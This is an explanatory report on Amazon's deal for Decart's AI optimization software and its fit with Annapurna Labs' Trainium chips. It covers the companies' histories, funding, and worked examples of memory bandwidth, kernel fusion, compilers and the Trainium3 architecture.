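# The Decart Optimization Stack and its integration into Amazon's Trainium chips at Annapurna Labs

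## Who are Decart and Annapurna Labs, and why does software decide how fast an AI chip runs?

On 23 November 2026, Amazon agreed to buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), software from the Israeli company Decart that makes AI models run faster on a given chip. Amazon will also hire Decart's three founders and their researchers and engineers if regulators approve the deal. Amazon did not disclose a price, but Dina (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*, cites a Bloomberg report that put it at about $7.5 billion, based on a person familiar with the matter. That is more than twenty times what Amazon paid in 2015 for Annapurna Labs, the company that designs its AI chips. The difference is hard to understand without knowing how little of a chip's potential speed an ordinary program achieves.

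### Decart

Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev met in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's technological intelligence corps, and registered Decart in September 2023. Leitersdorf, the chief executive, had finished a doctorate in computer science at 23. Shalev, the chief product officer, had spent 13 years in the unit, where he ran large AI infrastructure projects. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, gives this account and lists a third co-founder, Dean's younger brother Orian, who became chief scientist. Decart (2024) named only Dean and Shalev in the press release introducing the company, but coverage of the Amazon deal names all three.

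Decart started with optimization and came to models later. According to *Partnering with Decart*, a note by Sequoia Capital, the venture firm that led its first large funding round, the founders began by speeding up training and inference (running a trained model to produce output), then built a platform from the results and sold it to enterprises. Contrary Research describes the buyers as cloud providers and AI labs but does not name them. A news item from the Technion, the university where Leitersdorf earned his doctorate, put revenue from accelerating GPUs, the Nvidia-style processors that run most AI, at tens of millions of dollars around August 2025.

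In a late-2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Decart's Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, Leitersdorf said that many people that summer expected real-time AI video to have to wait for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Decart got it running on the existing H100 by changing both the model and the software beneath it. The model needed a different training procedure and a somewhat different architecture. The engineers also wrote their own low-level programs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and replaced parts of PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build neural networks. Leitersdorf said neither set of changes would have worked alone. He also said that Decart's first video model trained in 20 hours, while the best labs would have needed about two weeks, partly because their training runs kept crashing. He based that comparison on conversations with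 other labs, not on a published measurement.

The video model was Oasis, which Decart released in October 2024. It is a world model, which generates an environment frame by frame and responds to what the user does in it. The first version imitated Minecraft without a game engine, and a million people tried it within days, according to Contrary Research. Oasis 3, from June 2026, generates driving scenes for developers of autonomous vehicles. Decart began a second line in mid-2025 with Mirage, which restyled live video, and continued it under the name Lucy. Lucy 2.5, from July 2026, edits a live stream at 1080p and 30 frames per second. Both lines run on DOS, so they have served as demonstrations of it as well as products. Amazon is not buying either line, according to *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026).

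Decart's valuation rose quickly. Sequoia Capital led a seed round of $21 million in October 2024, and Benchmark led a further $32 million that December. SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024) gives the valuation in the December round as a reported $500 million. By August 2025, when Decart raised another $100 million, it was valued at $3.1 billion. Leitersdorf told Garfinkle (2025), in *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, that the company had spent less than $10 million of the $153 million it had raised and did not need the new money. In May 2026 Radical Ventures led a round of $300 million, with Nvidia among the new investors and Amazon as a strategic customer. Calcalist's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* estimates the valuation at $4 billion. Decart's own announcement put the total raised at over $450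 million but gave no valuation.

### Annapurna Labs

*Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that three veterans of Intel and Broadcom founded Annapurna Labs in 2011. Amazon bought the small Israeli start-up in 2015 for $350 million, but not for AI. The team's first chips for Amazon handled data storage and network traffic in the data centers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. That work continues in Nitro, a family of chips that runs networking, storage and security there. Graviton, a general-purpose processor for websites, databases and other everyday computing, followed in 2018. Inferentia, Annapurna's first AI chip, came in 2019 and was for inference only. Trainium came in 2020 and does both training and inference. Its third generation, Trainium3, has been on the market since December 2025.

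Amazon wanted its own AI chips so that it would depend less on Nvidia, whose GPUs cost up to $40,000 each at the time Goldman wrote. Those chips also needed good software. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Goldman that one of Nvidia's biggest advantages was the years it had put into its CUDA software. When Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, first got access to Trainium, he tried to implement a few small neural networks and found that some basic functions did not work. He wrote up the faults, and Annapurna fixed them over successive rounds of testing. In December 2024 Anthropic reported that its Claude Haiku 3.5 model ran 60% faster than a baseline after optimization for Trainium2. Goldman does not say what the baseline ran on, so the figure may combine better software with a newer chip.

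Schultz reports in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, an article on Amazon's own site, that Claude models now run on more than a million Trainium2 chips and that OpenAI has committed to two gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027. Amazon's chip business as a whole, including Graviton, brings in revenue at a rate of over $25 billion a year, according to the article, which also lists Decart among the start-ups that use Trainium. In a fleet of a million chips, software that gets 10% more work from each chip adds as much capacity as another 100,000 chips, which Amazon would otherwise have to build, house and power.

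### Why a chip seldom reaches its rated speed

A chip's rated speed is the number of arithmetic operations it would perform each second if its arithmetic units never paused. For Trainium3, Deutscher gives 2.52 petaflops, or 2,520 trillion operations a second, on FP8 data, which are numbers stored in eight bits. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, a technical guide that uses Trainium as its case study, traces this figure to the chip's eight cores, each of which has a matrix-multiplication unit that can do 315 trillion FP8 operations a second. The same units can do only 79 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip therefore has several rated speeds, and the advertised one is usually the highest.

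To keep those units busy, data must reach them in time. An AI chip has two main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor and is large enough to hold a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. SRAM sits inside the processor and is far faster but much smaller. Trainium's matrix unit works only on data in SRAM, so software must copy the weights in from HBM, a piece at a time, then copy the results back out. According to the guide, moving data on such chips takes most of the time and energy, while the arithmetic often takes little.

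Three kinds of software control that traffic. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Its author chooses how to divide the data, where to put each piece and which unit works on it. A compiler translates a whole model into instructions for a particular chip, optimizing them in the process. A runtime loads the compiled model and schedules its work while it runs. In an ordinary computer processor, hardware caches automatically keep recently used data nearby. On Trainium, the kernel and the compiler control where data is kept. When the working data do not fit into SRAM, the compiler must add transfers to and from HBM, and the arithmetic units wait. Two programs can therefore compute the same answer on the same chip at very different speeds.

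Engineers express the result as model FLOPS utilization (MFU):

MFU = operations the model needs per second ÷ operations the chip could do per second

The numerator of MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, so a program cannot raise its score by calculating something twice. In Decart's funding announcement of May 2026, Nafea Bshara, a vice president and co-founder of Annapurna Labs, said the Lucy2 model reached more than 80% MFU on Trainium3. He also said that most workloads in the industry waste a significant share of their hardware. Bshara was praising a partner's work on his own product, and he did not specify the number format, which matters because the chip's FP8 peak is four times its 16-bit peak.

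### A worked example on Trainium3

Amazon's specification for Trainium3 gives a memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second, the most data that can flow between HBM and the processor. Dividing the rated speed by the bandwidth shows how much arithmetic a program has to do on each byte it fetches:

2.52 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ÷ 4.9 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 514 operations per byte

A program that does more than 514 operations per byte can, in principle, keep the arithmetic units working all the time. Below that, the units will sometimes sit idle waiting for memory, however good the program's kernels are.

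A language model writing for a single user runs far below peak. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it must read all its weights again. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so at one byte per weight the chip does 2 operations per byte, and 2 ÷ 514 is about 0.4% of peak. Some designs read only a portion of their weights for each token, but the ratio of operations to bytes is the same.

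A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. Trainium3 can read all the weights 70 times a second, so a lone user gets at most 70 tokens a second. Each token takes about 14 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. A chip with ten times the arithmetic power and the same memory would be no faster. Fetching fewer bytes would help, for instance by storing each weight in four bits, and so would spreading the weights over several chips that read their shares in parallel.

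The other solution is to serve many people at once. Once a weight is in SRAM, the chip can use it to compute the next token for every waiting user before fetching another weight. The table gives the upper limits for the same model, counting only the weights.

| Users served at once | Operations per byte | Share of peak | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4% | 70 |
| 16 | 32 | 6% | 1,120 |
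| 64 | 128 | 25% | 4,480 |
| 257 | 514 | 100% | about 18,000 |

Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the chip's total output per second across all users. Up to 257 users, each user receives 70 tokens a second, so throughput rises in proportion to the number of users. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully occupied, and each additional user slows down the others.

Real systems stop well short of the bottom row, because each user also needs data that can't be shared with other users. A language model keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results that lets it refer back to earlier tokens without recomputing them, and reads it again for each new token. Suppose each user's cache takes one gigabyte. Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves room for 74 users after the weights are loaded. Each step then reads all 144 gigabytes, which takes 29 milliseconds, while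 the arithmetic on the weights takes about 4. Utilization is roughly 14%, and each user's speed drops from 70 tokens a second to 34. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* treats a range of inference techniques, from smaller number formats to compressed caches, as ways to reduce HBM traffic.

A video diffusion model makes a frame by removing noise in several passes, each of which processes the whole picture at once. If the model divides a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, the chip applies each weight it loads from HBM to all 3,600 patches. That gives 7,200 operations per byte, fourteen times the threshold, with only one viewer. Decart's live video can therefore use most of a chip's computing capacity without making viewers wait for a batch to fill.

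Generating video is difficult because it takes so much arithmetic. Contrary Research notes that diffusion models typically need many seconds of computation for one second of footage. Suppose the model above has 5 billion weights. One pass over 3,600 patches then takes 36 trillion operations, not counting the comparisons between patches. At 30 frames a second, a single Trainium3 chip can do at most 84 trillion operations per frame. The program must therefore reach at least 43% of the chip's peak speed to fit one pass into each frame, and at least 86% to fit two.

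Poorly optimized software can easily lose that much, even on a workload with plenty of arithmetic per byte. Between the large matrix multiplications, a model performs many small steps, such as rescaling a set of numbers, which do about one operation for each value they read. In a hypothetical layer where each of the 3,600 patches carries 4,096 one-byte values, the matrix multiplication takes 48 microseconds at full speed. If a separate kernel then does the rescaling, it has to fetch the result from HBM and write it back, which adds 6 microseconds while the matrix units may sit idle. Four such steps in a row bring utilization down to two thirds. Kernel fusion joins the small steps to the multiplication, so the values stay in SRAM until all the steps are done. This recovers most of the lost time without any change to the chip.

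## What is publicly known about how the Decart Optimization Stack works?

Decart has published no technical paper on DOS. Its list of publications up to November 2026 includes research on video memory, video editing and language model safety, but nothing on its optimization software. No public source code or full description of DOS has turned up either, and Deutscher noted in reporting on the Amazon deal that the company had shared no detailed information about how it works. The public evidence consists of a product page, a funding announcement, a few interviews, and the engineering passages in posts introducing Decart's video models.

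Decart's public descriptions differ on what DOS includes. On its product page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, Decart places DOS between the model and the chip, where it tunes the kernels, compilers and runtime so that the same model runs faster. In its May 2026 funding announcement, Decart lists hardware-aware model design, kernel tooling, proprietary compilers, inference optimization and "productization". If DOS only tunes the software beneath a model, a customer can bring a finished model and get the same answers sooner, but if it includes model design, some of the speed depends on changing the model and retraining it.

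In AI Time Journal's interview *Kfir Aberman, Founding Member at Decart* (2025), Aberman described two layers of optimization. He said the bottom layer is low-level GPU optimization that does not reduce quality. On top of it, Decart adds compression, distillation and choices of model architecture, which balance quality against speed.

### From GPU software to DOS 2.0

In the October 2024 press release that introduced the company, Decart described an "AI infrastructure platform" that sped up training and inference and kept training runs going through hardware faults. The release does not use the name DOS. According to Contrary Research, the founders were already licensing the software before that announcement, under contracts worth millions of dollars. In December 2024, SiliconANGLE described the software as one of Decart's two products and the game Oasis as the company's main focus.

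Leitersdorf was most specific about training. He told Sequoia Capital that GPU clusters crashed every few hours, sometimes because of dust on a cable between two machines, and that no error message pointed to the cause. Decart's engineers kept an internal document of about 200 pages on such failures. When one cluster arrived without shared storage, they joined the drives of the individual machines into a makeshift file system. They also used the cluster's idle CPUs to generate training data while the GPUs trained. Much of this is know-how about diagnosing faults. Decart still sells DOS for training as well as inference, but it has not said how much of that early work the product contains.

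In May 2026, alongside its funding round, Decart launched DOS 2.0 for language models, agents, video and world models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. The announcement gives speeds but does not explain what changed from the previous version. The timeline in Decart's *The most efficient AI lab in the world* shows no launch of a first version.

By then Decart reported "significant revenue" from licensing DOS to cloud providers, including the largest, and AI labs. It named Amazon as a strategic customer but identified no other licensee. On its product page, Decart also markets DOS to chip manufacturers as a way to show what their hardware can do.

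It is unclear what a licensee receives. According to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026), developers can spend months optimizing a model for a new chip, and Decart says DOS cuts this to a few weeks. Since the job still takes weeks, engineers probably do a good deal of the work, using DOS as a toolkit. Decart says the software fits into a customer's existing infrastructure, but no public manual explains what the customer installs or who does the tuning.

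### Designing the model to suit the chip

Decart gave its fullest technical account in July 2025, when it released MirageLSD, the model behind Mirage. To keep up with live video at 24 frames a second, the model had to finish each frame in under 40 milliseconds. Decart's engineers cut the arithmetic in two ways. They pruned the model, removing some of its weights and training the rest to compensate. They also used distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so that it could remove the noise from a frame in fewer passes. Going from eight passes to two, for example, would cut the arithmetic to a quarter.

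The engineers also sized the model's layers to suit the GPU. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices in blocks 128 columns wide. A layer with 130 columns then needs two blocks, and the second is almost empty, so nearly half the work is wasted. Trimming the layer to 128 columns halves the time and barely changes the model.

By January 2026 Decart had a more systematic method. Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2* says the company runs microbenchmarks, small programs that each measure the speed of one feature of a chip, and uses the results to build a model of the chip's behavior that is precise to the clock cycle. It then designs the neural network around the results. An engineer could use such a model to estimate how long a proposed layer would take to run before training it.

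Pruning and distillation speed up a model by reducing the computation it needs, so they do not alone raise MFU. Layers that fit the chip better do raise it, because the arithmetic units spend less time on empty blocks. A customer who wants to run an existing model unchanged cannot use any of these methods. Decart has not said whether DOS automates any of this design work or its researchers do it by hand for each model.

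### Kernels and kernel fusion

PyTorch runs a separate kernel for each operation in a model unless a compiler combines the operations. Running them separately adds HBM accesses. Red Hat's *Why is PyTorch compile so fast* (2026) explains that each GPU kernel launch also adds a small overhead. Kernel fusion reduces both the HBM accesses and the launch overhead.

An array of 500 million numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 1 GB. A model might have to multiply every number by a constant, add another constant, and replace any negative result with zero. If a separate kernel handles each step, each one reads 1 GB from HBM and writes 1 GB back, so 6 GB moves in total. At Trainium3's bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second, that takes about 1.2 milliseconds.

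A fused kernel loads a small piece of the array into SRAM, performs all three operations on it, writes the final result to HBM and moves on to the next piece. In total it reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic is the same, but the two intermediate arrays never reach HBM, so the work finishes in a third of the time.

Launch overhead hardly matters at this size, but it does matter for live video. The video model layer in the earlier example had an array of only about 15 MB. The table assumes, for illustration, that each launch takes 5 microseconds.

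| Size of array | Method | Memory transfers | Launches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | Three kernels | 1,224 µs | 15 µs | 1,239 µs |
| 1 GB | One fused kernel | 408 µs | 5 µs | 413 µs |
| 15 MB | Three kernels | 18 µs | 15 µs | 33 µs |
| 15 MB | One fused kernel | 6 µs | 5 µs | 11 µs |

Launches take about 1% of the time for the large array and almost half for the small one. Decart makes the same point in the Lucy 2 post, saying that chip designers had throughput in mind and that overheads that are negligible in large batches become important when a model must deliver one frame at a time.

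Fusion is easy when each output depends on a single input, as in this example. It is harder when an operation needs a whole row of numbers. To divide each number by the row's total, for instance, the kernel must compute the total first. Longer chains of operations may also need more SRAM for intermediate results.

A megakernel takes the idea to its limit. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes fusing a small language model's entire forward pass, one complete run through its layers, into a single kernel. Normally a GPU waits for one kernel to finish before it starts the next, which guarantees that the data are ready. A megakernel has no such boundaries, so the programmers had to coordinate the operations themselves and keep those running at the same time from competing for the chip's fast memory.

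Decart cites the Stanford work in its MirageLSD report and describes similar kernels for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. These kernels also transfer data between GPUs while the arithmetic continues. Lucy 2 also used megakernels. In July 2026, Decart's *Lucy 2.5* reported "more aggressive fusions and improved megakernels", which further reduced launch overhead and HBM traffic. That post refers to an "inference stack" and never mentions DOS, but Decart had said two months earlier that DOS powers Lucy. Fusion is therefore the best-documented technique in the product.

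Kernel fusion is also a standard technique. According to a PyTorch article, the framework's Inductor compiler automatically groups dependent operations into single kernels. vLLM, a free engine for serving language models, also uses fusion to speed up particular models. Any advantage Decart has in fusion must come from how much it fuses and how well the resulting kernels run, which outsiders cannot judge without the code. Decart also has not explained whether its "kernel tooling" generates kernels automatically or helps engineers write them.

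### Compilers

Engineers can write kernels by hand or use a compiler. According to Modular's *Kernel optimization for LLM inference*, handwritten kernels give precise control over memory and scheduling but require deep knowledge of the chip. Compilers save that labor but can fall behind new algorithms. Modular's *Kernel optimization tools* gives the example of TVM, an AI compiler that works best when a model's operations follow stable patterns. TVM struggles with methods such as FlashAttention, whose inventors designed the algorithm and the kernel together. Modular sells a competing product, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing tools.

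Decart says that DOS includes "proprietary compilers" but has said almost nothing more about them. It has not said what form of model they accept or what they produce. They might replace the chip maker's compiler and translate a model all the way into the chip's own instructions. They might instead reorganize the model and generate kernels that the chip maker's compiler then translates. Or Decart might supply kernels for the slowest operations and leave the rest to the chip maker's compiler.

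Deutscher considered it unclear whether Decart offers DOS as an alternative to the default compilers, and Decart's own statements do not make this clear either. CUDA programs ordinarily pass through Nvidia's compiler, so Decart's early kernels probably relied on it. For MirageLSD, however, Decart says it wrote GPU assembly code, in which the programmer chooses individual instructions and leaves much less to a compiler. As for Trainium, Bshara said in the May announcement that Decart had embraced Annapurna's newest software libraries, which suggests that it builds on at least some of Amazon's software.

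The amount of work each new chip creates for Decart depends on whether its stack sits on top of the chip maker's compiler or fully replaces it. Software built on the compiler can benefit when the compiler improves. Replacing the compiler gives Decart more control, but its engineers must then support every new generation of hardware themselves.

### The runtime and the video stream

The product page includes the runtime among the things DOS tunes, but the May announcement does not list it as a layer. Decart has not described a runtime of its own, though two pieces of work show what it does at the runtime level.

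Leitersdorf said that for the first version of Oasis, the engineers threw out PyTorch's garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs, and rewrote about half of it. He did not explain why, but such a change could help a live model, because a ten-millisecond pause that would be trivial in a long training run takes up almost a third of the time available for each frame at 30 frames a second.

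The other concerns the supply of video. Frames arrive over the internet at irregular intervals, so a fast GPU may have to wait for the next one. Decart's *Closing the Latency Gap* reports tests on Nvidia GPUs inside the network of Comcast, an American cable company. The software held frames briefly in a buffer and passed them on at a steady rate. GPU utilization stayed at 90–100%, but viewers saw the result slightly later. When Decart simulated extreme irregularity of 45 milliseconds, the buffer could not compensate, and the frame rate fell from about 30 frames per second to between 14 and 17.

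Decart does not define utilization in that test. The term usually means the share of time a GPU is running any kernel, even one that is waiting for memory, so it is a much weaker measure than MFU. Decart presents the buffer as part of its video pipeline and does not say whether DOS licensees receive it.

### Cheaper arithmetic during inference

Two of the three improvements to the inference stack in the Lucy 2.5 post reduce the time spent on arithmetic. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. Decart uses the formats MXFP8 and NVFP4, which use eight and four bits per number, respectively, and give each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor. The company reports that operations limited by arithmetic speed run up to four times faster, because the chips have circuits for these formats. The speed-up for a whole model is smaller. For example, if such operations take 80% of the time for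 each frame, making them four times faster reduces the total time to 40% of what it was, so the model runs 2.5 times faster. NVFP4 is an Nvidia format, so this part of the account applies at least partly to Nvidia chips.

The second improvement is to attention, the step in which a model compares parts of its input with one another. 3,600 patches make about 13 million pairs to compare, and doubling the patches quadruples the pairs. Decart says attention takes up most of its model's computation. Decart's software identifies redundant comparisons while the model runs and skips them, using special kernels to make the skipping worthwhile.

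Both methods can reduce quality, since quantization rounds the numbers and sparse attention leaves out part of the calculation. Decart says neither harms the output of Lucy 2.5, but the post includes no measurements to support this. It also does not specify whether a DOS customer can apply the same attention method to another model.

### Language models and the Cogito service

Most of what Decart has disclosed concerns video, but it also sells DOS for language models. Developers can use DOS directly through Cogito, Decart's service for running open language models, which charges by the token. Those who already use OpenAI's interface can switch by changing the web address and access key. Decart's *Overview*, the introduction to the service, says that Cogito is built on DOS and that DOS also directs each workload to the most suitable chip.

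Cogito also uses standard software. Decart's *Kimi K2.6* describes a fast version of a large Chinese model that runs on Nvidia B300 GPUs with SGLang, an open-source serving engine. One group of GPUs processes the user's prompt and another generates the answer. The documentation does not mention DOS's part. DOS may supply kernels that run inside SGLang, or this version may depend mainly on SGLang. In a version of the catalogue from early December 2026, Decart held the service to a uniform 70 tokens per second while it worked on adjusting capacity to demand, and offered its much faster tier only through its sales team.

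Unlike with video, memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can generate text for a single user. Speculative decoding is a common way to increase that speed. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, reading its weights only once. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the ceiling of 70 tokens a second in the earlier Trainium3 example rises to about 210, before accounting for the time drafting takes.

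Other providers are more open about such methods. In *430 tokens per second*, Crusoe, a competing cloud company, attributes its speed on Kimi K2.6 to custom kernels, quantization, a specially trained draft model and separate hardware for reading prompts and writing answers. vLLM's developers also describe how they trained a draft model. Decart has not said whether DOS uses speculative decoding, although its headline figure for DOS 2.0 is over 1,600 tokens per second for language models running as agents.

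## How is a Trainium chip built and programmed?

The techniques in DOS need different code on Trainium than on an Nvidia GPU because Annapurna organized its chip differently. A GPU spreads its arithmetic over many small processors, while Trainium3 uses eight large ones called NeuronCores. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that large cores usually suit generative AI better because they have less control overhead. Trainium also leaves more decisions to software than a GPU does, which makes it harder to program well.

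### Inside a NeuronCore

Each NeuronCore contains four engines, which can all work at the same time.

| Engine | Kind of operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Matrix multiplication | Multiplying a layer's inputs by its weights |
| Vector | Each result depends on several inputs | Adding up a row of numbers |
| Scalar | Each result depends on one input | Computing the exponential of every number |
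| GpSimd | General-purpose work | Picking the largest values from a list |

The Tensor Engine is a grid of 128 by 128 processing elements. According to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, each element does four multiplications and four additions per cycle on 8-bit numbers, and the engine runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second:

128 × 128 × 8 × 2.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 315 × 10¹² operations per second

Each element does only one multiplication and one addition per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so the chip's 16-bit peak is much lower.

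The Vector and Scalar Engines each do about 1.2 trillion operations a second, less than a two-hundredth of the Tensor Engine's 8-bit speed. This is usually enough because most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, but a slow step on either engine can leave the Tensor Engine idle. In attention, for example, the model computes a score for every pair of tokens or patches, takes the exponential of each score, and uses the results in a second matrix multiplication. If 128 numbers describe each token, the two multiplications take 512 operations per score. For a million scores, the Tensor Engine needs 1.6 microseconds at its 8-bit speed, while the Scalar Engine, at 128 scores per cycle, needs 6.5 microseconds for the exponentials. Annapurna therefore gave Trainium3's Vector Engine an exponential instruction that is four times as fast, so the exponentials take about as long as the multiplications.

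GpSimd is meant for operations that don't fit the other engines. Patel and colleagues wrote that it can run any C++ code. However, *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that AWS's official tool for custom GpSimd code supports only the first Trainium generation and its sister chip Inferentia2, and that the compiler rejects such code for Trainium3. The researchers had to work out how Amazon's runtime loads GpSimd programs and then build a tool to insert theirs.

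### Memory and data movement

The main SRAM in each NeuronCore, the State Buffer (SBUF), holds 32 MiB, and all four engines can access it. A second SRAM of 2 MiB, the Partial Sum Buffer (PSUM), collects the results of matrix multiplications. AWS's *The Trainium Memory Hierarchy* puts SBUF bandwidth at about 20 times that of HBM. The chip's eight SBUFs hold 256 MiB in total, while its four HBM stacks hold 144 GiB, more than 500 times as much.

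Trainium3 has 128 dedicated direct memory access (DMA) engines, which copy data between HBM and SRAM while the compute engines keep working. Copying in small pieces usually wastes bandwidth, because every transfer has a fixed overhead. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium reached its peak HBM bandwidth even with small transfers in SemiAnalysis microbenchmarks from November 2026. It says this is impossible on Nvidia GPUs and attributes the result to special circuits that prepare the instructions for each transfer. Efficient small transfers matter most for work that arrives in small amounts, such as one video frame at a time.

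Amazon's engineers, including Bshara, taught the SemiAnalysis team the architecture and helped validate the experiments, so the tests were not fully independent. But SemiAnalysis publishes its benchmark code, and others with access to the chips can repeat the measurements.

Trainium3 also has separate cores for collective operations, in which chips working on the same model exchange data. On Nvidia and AMD GPUs, these exchanges run on the same processors as the arithmetic, and programmers must decide how many to give to each. Patel and colleagues describe this tuning as so complex that only the most advanced users attempt it. On Trainium, communication takes no processors away from the arithmetic. The collective cores can also send data from one chip's SRAM to another's without going through HBM.

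Amazon's documents differ on some figures. The programming guide gives 4.7 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth and 20 collective cores, while AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives 4.9 terabytes per second and 16 cores. At the lower bandwidth, a program would need about 536 operations per byte to keep the chip busy, instead of 514.

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Suppose one NeuronCore has to multiply the inputs for 512 tokens by a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, all in 16-bit numbers. The weights take up 32 MiB, which would fill the SBUF and leave no room for the inputs or results, so software has to load them in parts.

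The Tensor Engine also processes matrices in pieces, called tiles. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* gives the maximum tile size as 128 by 128 for weights and 128 by 512 for inputs. The weight matrix is 32 tiles wide and 32 tiles deep, so the multiplication takes 1,024 passes.

1. DMA engines copy the inputs and a block of weights from HBM into the SBUF.
2. The Tensor Engine loads one weight tile, so that each processing element holds one weight.
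3. The engine streams an input tile across the grid. Each element multiplies the inputs that reach it by its weight and adds the products to running sums.
4. The sums go to PSUM. Each final result needs 4,096 products, but one pass covers only 128 of them, so the engine repeats steps 2 and 3 for 32 pairs of tiles and adds every pass to the same place in PSUM.
5. The Vector or Scalar Engine moves the finished tile from PSUM to the SBUF. It can perform a small operation on the way, such as rescaling the numbers, which is how kernel fusion works on this chip.
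6. DMA engines write the result to HBM, unless the next operation can take it directly from the SBUF.

A pass takes about 512 cycles, one per token, so the arithmetic takes:

1,024 × 512 ÷ (2.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 218 microseconds

The weights, inputs and results add up to 40 MiB. With an eighth of the chip's HBM bandwidth, one core needs about 68 microseconds to move them. If the Tensor Engine waits during all the transfers, the job takes 287 microseconds and utilization is 76%. If the DMA engines fetch the next block of weights while the Tensor Engine works on the current one, the transfers add almost nothing to the total time.

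This overlap matters more with 8-bit numbers, because the arithmetic takes only 55 microseconds. The transfers take about 38 microseconds, assuming 16-bit results, so a program that didn't overlap the two would reach only about 60% utilization.

### What the software has to decide

GPUs have hardware caches, which Trainium lacks, and each GPU processor can switch to another group of threads while one waits for memory. GPU programmers still place important data by hand, so the difference from Trainium is one of degree.

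On Trainium, the programmer or the compiler must make good use of the SBUF's fast memory without overfilling it. They must also arrange the data so that the dimension the Tensor Engine sums over runs across the SBUF's 128 partitions. The choice of which matrix stays still in the engine's grid determines the orientation of the result. If the next operation needs the other orientation, the chip must transpose the result, swapping its rows and columns. Trainium3 can do this in the background during another multiplication, but earlier generations could not.

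Some operations can run on either the Vector or the Scalar Engine, so the programmer can shift work to whichever is less busy. The compiler automatically makes each engine wait for the results it needs from another.

Software also determines how much of the chip a program treats as one device. When Trainium3 went on sale, a program could use each NeuronCore separately or combine cores in pairs, according to Patel and colleagues. Pairing the cores gave the program four devices with 36 gigabytes of HBM each. A 70-gigabyte model, like the one in the earlier example, would fit on the chip but not on one of those devices, so its developer had to split it up. Expert programmers like this control, but it makes extra work for researchers who want to test an idea quickly.

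Compiled code can also depend on the shape of the data. *DIFFLET* (2026) presents an inference engine for diffusion models on Trainium2 and describes compiling each part of a model in advance for inputs of a fixed size. An image of a different size needs either padding or another compiled version. AWS says Trainium3 has hardware support for changing shapes, but AWS's PyTorch software may still have to recompile for a new shape.

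*NeuronMLP* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a poor choice can slow a computation on the first-generation Trainium. The test multiplied an input matrix by one weight matrix, then the result by another. Doing this in two separate steps, with the intermediate result sent through HBM, took 1.57 milliseconds. A simple fused kernel avoided sending the intermediate result through HBM but took 18.06 milliseconds, more than eleven times as long.

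The slowdown came from the limited size of the SRAM. The final result was too wide to produce at once, so the kernel worked through 16 blocks of columns. For each block, it recalculated the intermediate result and refetched the same data from HBM. This quadrupled the arithmetic and raised memory traffic from about 300 megabytes to more than 3,100. The researchers' improved kernel calculates several rows of the intermediate result, keeps them in SRAM and reuses them for every block. Fusion saves time on Trainium only if the programmer plans what stays in SRAM.

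### From PyTorch to the chip

Most developers leave these decisions to Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium, which includes a compiler, a runtime, libraries and a profiler. Until recently, they had to use it through PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that lacked support for many of PyTorch's standard functions for splitting work across chips and required researchers to insert special commands throughout their code. In October 2026, AWS released a public beta of TorchNeuron, which supports PyTorch directly (AWS, 2026). In principle, developers now only have to change the device name in a program from "cuda" to "neuron".

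Eager mode, one of TorchNeuron's two ways to run a model, runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. This is convenient for experiments because a researcher can stop and inspect any intermediate result. But Neuron compiles each operation separately and fuses them only if the developer turns on a setting. AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* also explains that an operation without a Trainium version runs on the server's ordinary processor. The model still works but may be much slower.

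The other way is torch.compile, which gathers the model's operations into a graph and compiles them together. TorchNeuron passes the graph to Amazon's compiler instead of PyTorch's Inductor. If PyTorch can't capture part of the program, for example because the next step depends on the data, it splits the graph. The compiler then works on smaller parts of the model and has fewer chances to optimize it.

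SemiAnalysis spent a couple of weeks testing training on Trainium3 racks. In *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) called the experience great but reported "a couple of bugs". They judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem", though improving quickly. Training is a hard test because researchers keep changing their models and so need many different PyTorch functions to work. Models in commercial service change more slowly, and engineers can tune the software for the few that matter most.

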